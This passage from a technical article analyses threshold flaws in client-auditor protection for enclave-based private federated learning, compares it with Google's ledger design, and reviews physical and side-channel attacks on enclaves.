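This leaves out ties. If the two numbers are equal, the remaining honest auditors are just enough to approve a second enclave.

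For example, suppose there are 100 clients, 10 of whom are corrupt, and the system draws 9 auditors with τ = 7. The paper's condition counts a failure only if at least six auditors are corrupt, but five are enough. The honest auditors are then Ben, Carl, Dev and Eve, and the server starts two enclaves from the same version of the record:

| Enclave | Corrupt signatures | Honest signatures | Total |
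|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Ben and Carl | 7 |
| Second | The same 5 clients | Dev and Eve | 7 |

The server relays all the messages, so it can show each enclave's report to a different pair of honest auditors. Both enclaves then reach the threshold without any honest auditor signing twice. Because the enclaves have the same noise seeds, the server can now carry out the subtraction attack.

Four corrupt auditors would not be enough. Each enclave would then need three honest signatures, making six in total, and there would be only five honest auditors. In general, a fork is possible when a ≥ 2τ − n. These are the probabilities for the example:

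| Threshold and condition | Corrupt auditors needed for a fork | Probability per round |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 7, ignoring ties | 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| τ = 7, counting ties | 5 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| τ = 8, counting ties | 7 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

With τ = 7, counting ties makes a fork about 27 times as likely. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability of at least one fork rises from about 1.3% to 30%.

Raising τ by one always restores the paper's bound, because it raises the number of corrupt auditors needed by two, while ties lower that number by only one. However, one fewer auditor can then drop out. In the example, eight of the nine auditors would have to respond in every round, instead of seven.

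### How many auditors a large system needs

Raising the threshold τ protects privacy by making forks less likely, but it also makes dropouts more likely to leave a round without enough signatures. Drawing more auditors reduces both risks, because the fractions of corrupt clients and dropouts vary less in a larger sample.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate how many auditors a system with 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds would need. They require the probability of a privacy failure over the whole run to be at most 10⁻⁸, and set the same limit for an interruption caused by dropouts. If 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough.

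The paper does not give the value of τ for this case, but 86 meets both limits even when ties count. A fork would then need at least 43 corrupt auditors, and a random draw contains about 13 on average. The probability of a fork at any point in the run is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Omitting ties therefore does not change the figure of 129 auditors, but it matters for smaller groups and for systems that set τ as low as the paper's formula allows.

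The limit on interruptions assumes that corrupt auditors sign when asked. If they all refuse and 10% of the honest auditors drop out, about 19% of auditors fail to sign on average. With 129 auditors and τ = 86, the probability of at least one interruption in 10,000 rounds is then about 30%. A group of malicious clients could therefore disrupt an honest server's training by refusing to sign, although this wouldn't weaken privacy.

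Each client has little extra work to do. The whole run needs 1.29 million audits, so only about one client in eight would act as an auditor. An auditor receives 5,038 bytes and sends back 64. A client that contributes to training receives 5,194 extra bytes and sends 144 bytes in addition to its update. These sizes do not grow with the number of clients or the size of the model.

The trusted program is also short, with about 700 lines of code excluding libraries and the part that adds up updates. ROTE and Nimble, two systems that protect saved state by having several enclaves agree on it, have about 1,100 and 2,300 lines. A short program is easier to check for errors, though the clients' phones also need reliable code for checking the enclaves' reports. Takagi and Hasegawa acknowledge that this is difficult across many types of phone, and suggest that an outside verification service could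 check the reports instead.

### The computer-checked part

Takagi and Hasegawa used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols or proves that none exist within a given model. In their model, the adversary can intercept and replay messages and give an enclave any earlier version of the record, but it can't break the cryptography.

Tamarin proved that two different updates can never follow the same version of the record. It also found a sequence of steps in which an update completes again with the same input after a first attempt, which models recovery from a crash. This shows that recovery is possible, but not that it always succeeds.

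The model replaces the group of auditors with one honest auditor and assumes this auditor signs only once for each version. It does not include corrupt auditors, random selection or the threshold τ. The check therefore supports the basic protocol but could not have found the missing tie.

### Google's alternative

Google has built a system that protects the training state with additional enclaves instead of client auditors. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's main component, a "ledger" that runs in enclaves and holds the keys to clients' encrypted data. Each phone attaches an access policy to its data, listing which programs may use the data and how many times. The ledger gives a key only to an enclave that meets the policy.

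Eichner and colleagues designed this partly to prevent the same subtraction attack. Several enclaves store copies of the ledger's state and use Raft, a standard protocol, to agree on every change. Google also records the policies and code in a public log so outsiders can check what the programs do.

Google now uses this approach to train models for its phone keyboard, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and enclaves on Google's servers then do all the training, including the updates that phones used to compute. An enclave can release a result only if it updates the ledger's state in the same step.

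Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its state after every round. If it crashes during round 206, a new enclave may continue from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205. It can safely repeat rounds 201 to 205, because nobody outside the enclaves has seen their results. The system will not let it go back further, because running round 200 again could release a second model with different noise.

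Since all the data arrive before training begins, the program can also space out each person's participation evenly. Daly and colleagues compare the new system with the old one for an English model, after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices each:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one device could join | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum gap between those rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Relative noise needed for the same privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |

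They also tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. It used a third of the existing model's privacy budget and performed about as well on measures such as typing speed. For Gaussian noise, its budget corresponds to a μ of about 0.66, compared with 1.13 for the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The two designs depend on different assumptions:

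| | Takagi and Hasegawa | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What protects against repeated rounds | Randomly chosen clients | A group of enclaves that store the same state |
| Where updates are computed | On phones | In server enclaves |
| Limit on fake clients | Needed for auditing | Not needed for privacy |
| Recovery if most enclaves crash | Possible with the sealed file and enough auditors | The stored state may be lost |
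| Evidence so far | A prototype, with measurements of code and message sizes | Keyboard models in production |

A significant weakness of client auditing is that it depends on a limit on the number of fake clients. The company that trains the model often controls the app and its accounts, so it might be able to register millions of fake clients, and the system would then rely on the key directory to detect them. In Google's system, trusted code adds all the noise and clients play no part in protecting the state, so the guarantee for Ana would hold even if every other client were fake.

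Takagi and Hasegawa object that systems like Google's need more trusted code and can't recover securely if most of their enclaves fail. But such a failure need not expose anyone's data, because the ledger keeps its usage records together with the decryption keys. Restarting the ledger to wipe the records also wipes the keys, which makes the data unreadable.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Both designs depend on enclaves to keep secrets and run the correct code. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail that extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which is the threat that enclaves are supposed to withstand, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

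The manufacturers disagree. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats that the company does not aim to protect against this kind of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix.

Client auditing can't protect phones' updates if the enclave is compromised. If the server obtained the key that signs enclave reports, it could run its own program outside the enclave and forge reports for that program. Honest auditors would approve the program, and phones would send it their updates. An attacker who could only read the enclave's memory would still see the updates before the enclave added noise.

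Takagi and Hasegawa suggest renting servers from a cloud provider, so that the company training the model has no physical access to them. This moves the trust to the cloud provider and gives no extra protection if the same company runs the data centre. Google's 2024 design also excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

Google researchers found that an insider could get around differential privacy in their own system without tampering with the hardware, by watching the lengths of encrypted messages or the amount of memory in use (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*). They now add random padding to hide the message lengths and have proposed a similar defence for memory use.

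Secure computation could reduce the dependence on enclaves. Client auditors could check the cohorts while a protocol like that of Ball and colleagues summed the updates, so that no enclave would handle them unencrypted. But clients would then have to supply the noise, and corrupt clients could leave theirs out. Eichner and colleagues suggest running each party to a secure computation in a separate enclave, using processors from different manufacturers in different data centres. An attacker would then have to break into several enclaves to get the data.
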